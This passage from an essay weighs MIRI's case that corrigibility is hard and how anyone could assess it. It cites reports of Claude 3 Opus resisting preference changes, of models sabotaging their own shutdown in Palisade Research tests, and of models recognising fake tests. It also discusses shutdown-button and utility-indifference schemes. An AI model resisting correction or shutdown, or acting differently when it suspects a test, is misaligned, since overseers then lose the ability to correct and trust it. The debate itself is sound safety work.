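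MIRI doubts that tests on weaker systems can settle the matter. It compares them to testing Bob, a candidate for dictator of a country, by making him mock dictator of a town where the residents can still beat him up. His good behaviour there reveals little about what he would do with an army. MIRI is right that anyone who infers a superintelligence's behaviour from laboratory tests depends on an untested theory of how minds change as they grow more powerful, but its own prediction that corrigibility won't survive depends on such a theory too.

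### Which evidence counts

The most serious objection in the comments on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* is that MIRI and other pessimists count evidence only when it favours them. The resources say that well-informed people had predicted in the 2000s the result of a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus resisted changes to its preferences. But the commenter who raised the objection pointed out that a follow-up study found that similarly capable models often don't behave this way. The commenter complained that when an alarming result turns out to have an ordinary explanation, pessimists say their theory was only ever about superintelligence.

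Some of the replies were good. The commenter had also cited an experiment by Palisade Research in which models sabotaged their own shutdown, and blamed confusion about the instructions. A Palisade employee answered that confusion doesn't explain everything, since some models sabotaged shutdown even when told explicitly which instruction took priority. Another reader argued that a capable model recognizes an obviously fake test, so its behaviour there is no evidence of what it would do in a real situation.

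That last reply is too strong for MIRI's purposes, because if it is true, the experiment with Claude 3 Opus isn't evidence for MIRI's view either. If a model's resistance to modification is evidence for the claim, then a lack of resistance must be evidence against it. Suppose someone gives the claim even odds, and expects a model to resist modification with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. Seeing resistance should raise the claim's probability to about 0.67, and seeing none should lower it to about 0.36.

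Critics also disagreed about which step of the argument fails. The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit blamed the expected utility framework. He argued that evolution has optimized animals for a very long time and they still don't behave like expected utility maximizers, because computation takes resources and a perfect maximizer would need more of it than the universe can supply. Another critic thought the framework was sound but that people make errors when they use it to infer what goals an AI will have. A third expected no conflict if an AI's only goal is to be corrigible. Each of them could name a step, which is a clear improvement on Ngo's position in 2021.

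The commenter who proposed the growth calculation also said that about twenty papers like the one from 2015 would justify MIRI's confidence. Each would weaken the assumptions in a different way, prove what is impossible under them, and list every way around the proof. Thornley's and Nayebi's theorems are a start. As a warning, the commenter cited VC dimension, a classical measure of how many patterns a model can fit. Judged by this measure, very large neural networks seemed certain to memorize their training data without learning anything general. The mathematics was sound, but it predicted the behavior of trained networks poorly.

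### Confidence without grounds one can state

If no wording of the claim can be fully assessed, one response is that nobody should be confident either way. A reader of a written exchange between Soares and Joe Carlsmith found Yudkowsky's picture plausible, but couldn't see how anyone could be more than 95% sure of it. They thought that without much more solid evidence, people can't form confident beliefs about how hard it is to correct systems that nobody yet knows how to build.

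Shah had described much the same reaction to Yudkowsky. He usually agreed that each piece of the argument was a reason safety isn't guaranteed, but not that it was a reason we are almost certainly dead. He had tried to make airtight arguments for doom, and mostly failed. For example, if he argued that human values are very complicated, he had to admit that a superintelligence will know what those values are, and that pointing it at them shouldn't take much more information.

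Yudkowsky answered with a comparison to rockets. He said people imagine that something special has to go wrong for a rocket to explode, when in fact every rocket tends to explode unless its designers constrain every part of it, and the first few usually explode anyway. He added that with forces this powerful, surprises are mostly unpleasant. Soares gave the optimists' reply, that many things work out easily and people soon stop noticing them. The rocket comparison is a good reason to expect trouble with any ambitious first attempt, but it would apply equally to a property that nobody considers anti-natural.

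Defenders of Yudkowsky's confidence say that long practice can give people knowledge they can't put into words. The introduction to *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* says the book should have admitted that its authors' confidence is "pretty weird" and that readers may reasonably not share it. One commenter thought it crazy to rely on unexplained intuitions when human extinction is at stake, and asked why MIRI doesn't write down its hypotheses and count the evidence. The reply was that experts have intuitions like this all the time, and that they should say so and then explain them as well as they can.

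Yudkowsky has a similar view of expertise. In the log by Soares and colleagues, he worried that some of his abstract arguments persuade only people who have made real discoveries. He also said that real science passes from mentor to student in rare lineages, so a country can spend heavily on universities and journals and get very little real science.

Whether to trust an unspoken intuition depends largely on how the person acquired it. A nurse who senses that a baby is about to fall ill finds out within a day whether she was right, and after a thousand babies her sense is good evidence even if she can't explain it. Yudkowsky and his colleagues had similar feedback on formal designs, because when somebody proposed an agent, somebody else found the flaw within minutes or hours. So their intuitions about agents that maximize expected utility deserve a good deal of trust. But the claim that corrigibility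 is anti-natural in trained systems depends on what training does to a mind as it becomes superhuman, and they had no such feedback on that.

Yudkowsky also had grounds that he could state but preferred not to publish. These are easier to deal with than grounds he could not put into words, since he could show them privately to a critic both sides trust. Ngo, who heard only the grounds Yudkowsky was willing to share, wrote that he found the arguments about consequentialism less convincing than he had expected.

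Much practical advice doesn't depend on who is right about this. Shah claimed only that the approaches under discussion aren't overwhelmingly likely to fail, and the commenter who objected to relying on intuitions still thought people should stop building superintelligence.

### What a listener can use instead

Someone who can't assess the argument can look at the speaker's record. In the log by Soares and colleagues, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether he had predicted, between 2008 and 2015, what AI would be able to do before AGI. Yudkowsky couldn't think of any such prediction, and said he usually can't tell such things from his model. He credited Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, with something like an advance prediction of what GPT-3 could do. Yudkowsky's record is better on the idea that an AI will protect its goals, which he and others described long before any experiment showed it.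 But there is very little record of how well he predicts which trained habits survive an increase in capability, which is what a listener would most like to know.

It would also help if people who start from different assumptions kept running into the same difficulty. MIRI's workshops included several kinds of mathematician, including a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and none of them had a really good idea. MIRI acknowledges that the workshops didn't exhaust the subject, since the world has put far less effort into it than into string theory.

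A listener can also do the exercises. The resources now include something like the one Yudkowsky described to Ngo in 2021, as a dialogue in which a programmer keeps suggesting ways to switch an AI from one utility function to another and learns each time what goes wrong. A reader of *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* tried it and within minutes had a scheme with no visible faults. After being advised to compare it with Stuart Armstrong's old papers, the reader found that it was nearly the same as utility indifference, with a known fix for agents that arrange to be shut down when the news is bad. But the reader didn't acquire Yudkowsky's intuition, and still thought the scheme solved the narrow problem of switching goals and wondered why MIRI describes that problem as open. The reader may have stopped too early, because the 2015 version of utility indifference gave the agent no reason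 to mend a broken shutdown button. Even so, the exercise isn't a reliable way to pass on the intuition if it can leave a capable person more optimistic than before.

Ngo came to favour a more demanding version of this. In MIRI's closing question thread, opened in March 2022, participants discussed his suggestion that further debate about Yudkowsky's worldview would probably run into the same disagreements about abstractions. He thought it would be more productive for others to understand that worldview deeply enough to rederive its conclusions themselves, and to find new explanations that clarify the disagreements.

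Christiano guessed in the thread that debate had worked so badly because Yudkowsky believes in strong regularities that hold across all plausible futures. On this account, a hopeful scenario that breaks one of these regularities looks very improbable to Yudkowsky, while the other person thinks it is unlikely only because it is detailed. More examples won't resolve this disagreement, but someone who rederived the regularity could explain where it comes from.

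Asking people to rederive the conclusion is a fair test only if a serious attempt that ends in doubt also counts as evidence. Otherwise, people can always tell anyone who fails to reach the conclusion to do more exercises. Harms, who is more sympathetic to MIRI's views than most people, has made such an attempt. He found the same tension between competence and corrigibility, but he wrote in 2025 that he doesn't see why Soares and Yudkowsky are so sure it will outweigh a nearly corrigible AI's tendency to correct itself. He thinks people basically have to find out by testing, and that the test is too dangerous to run on a superintelligence.
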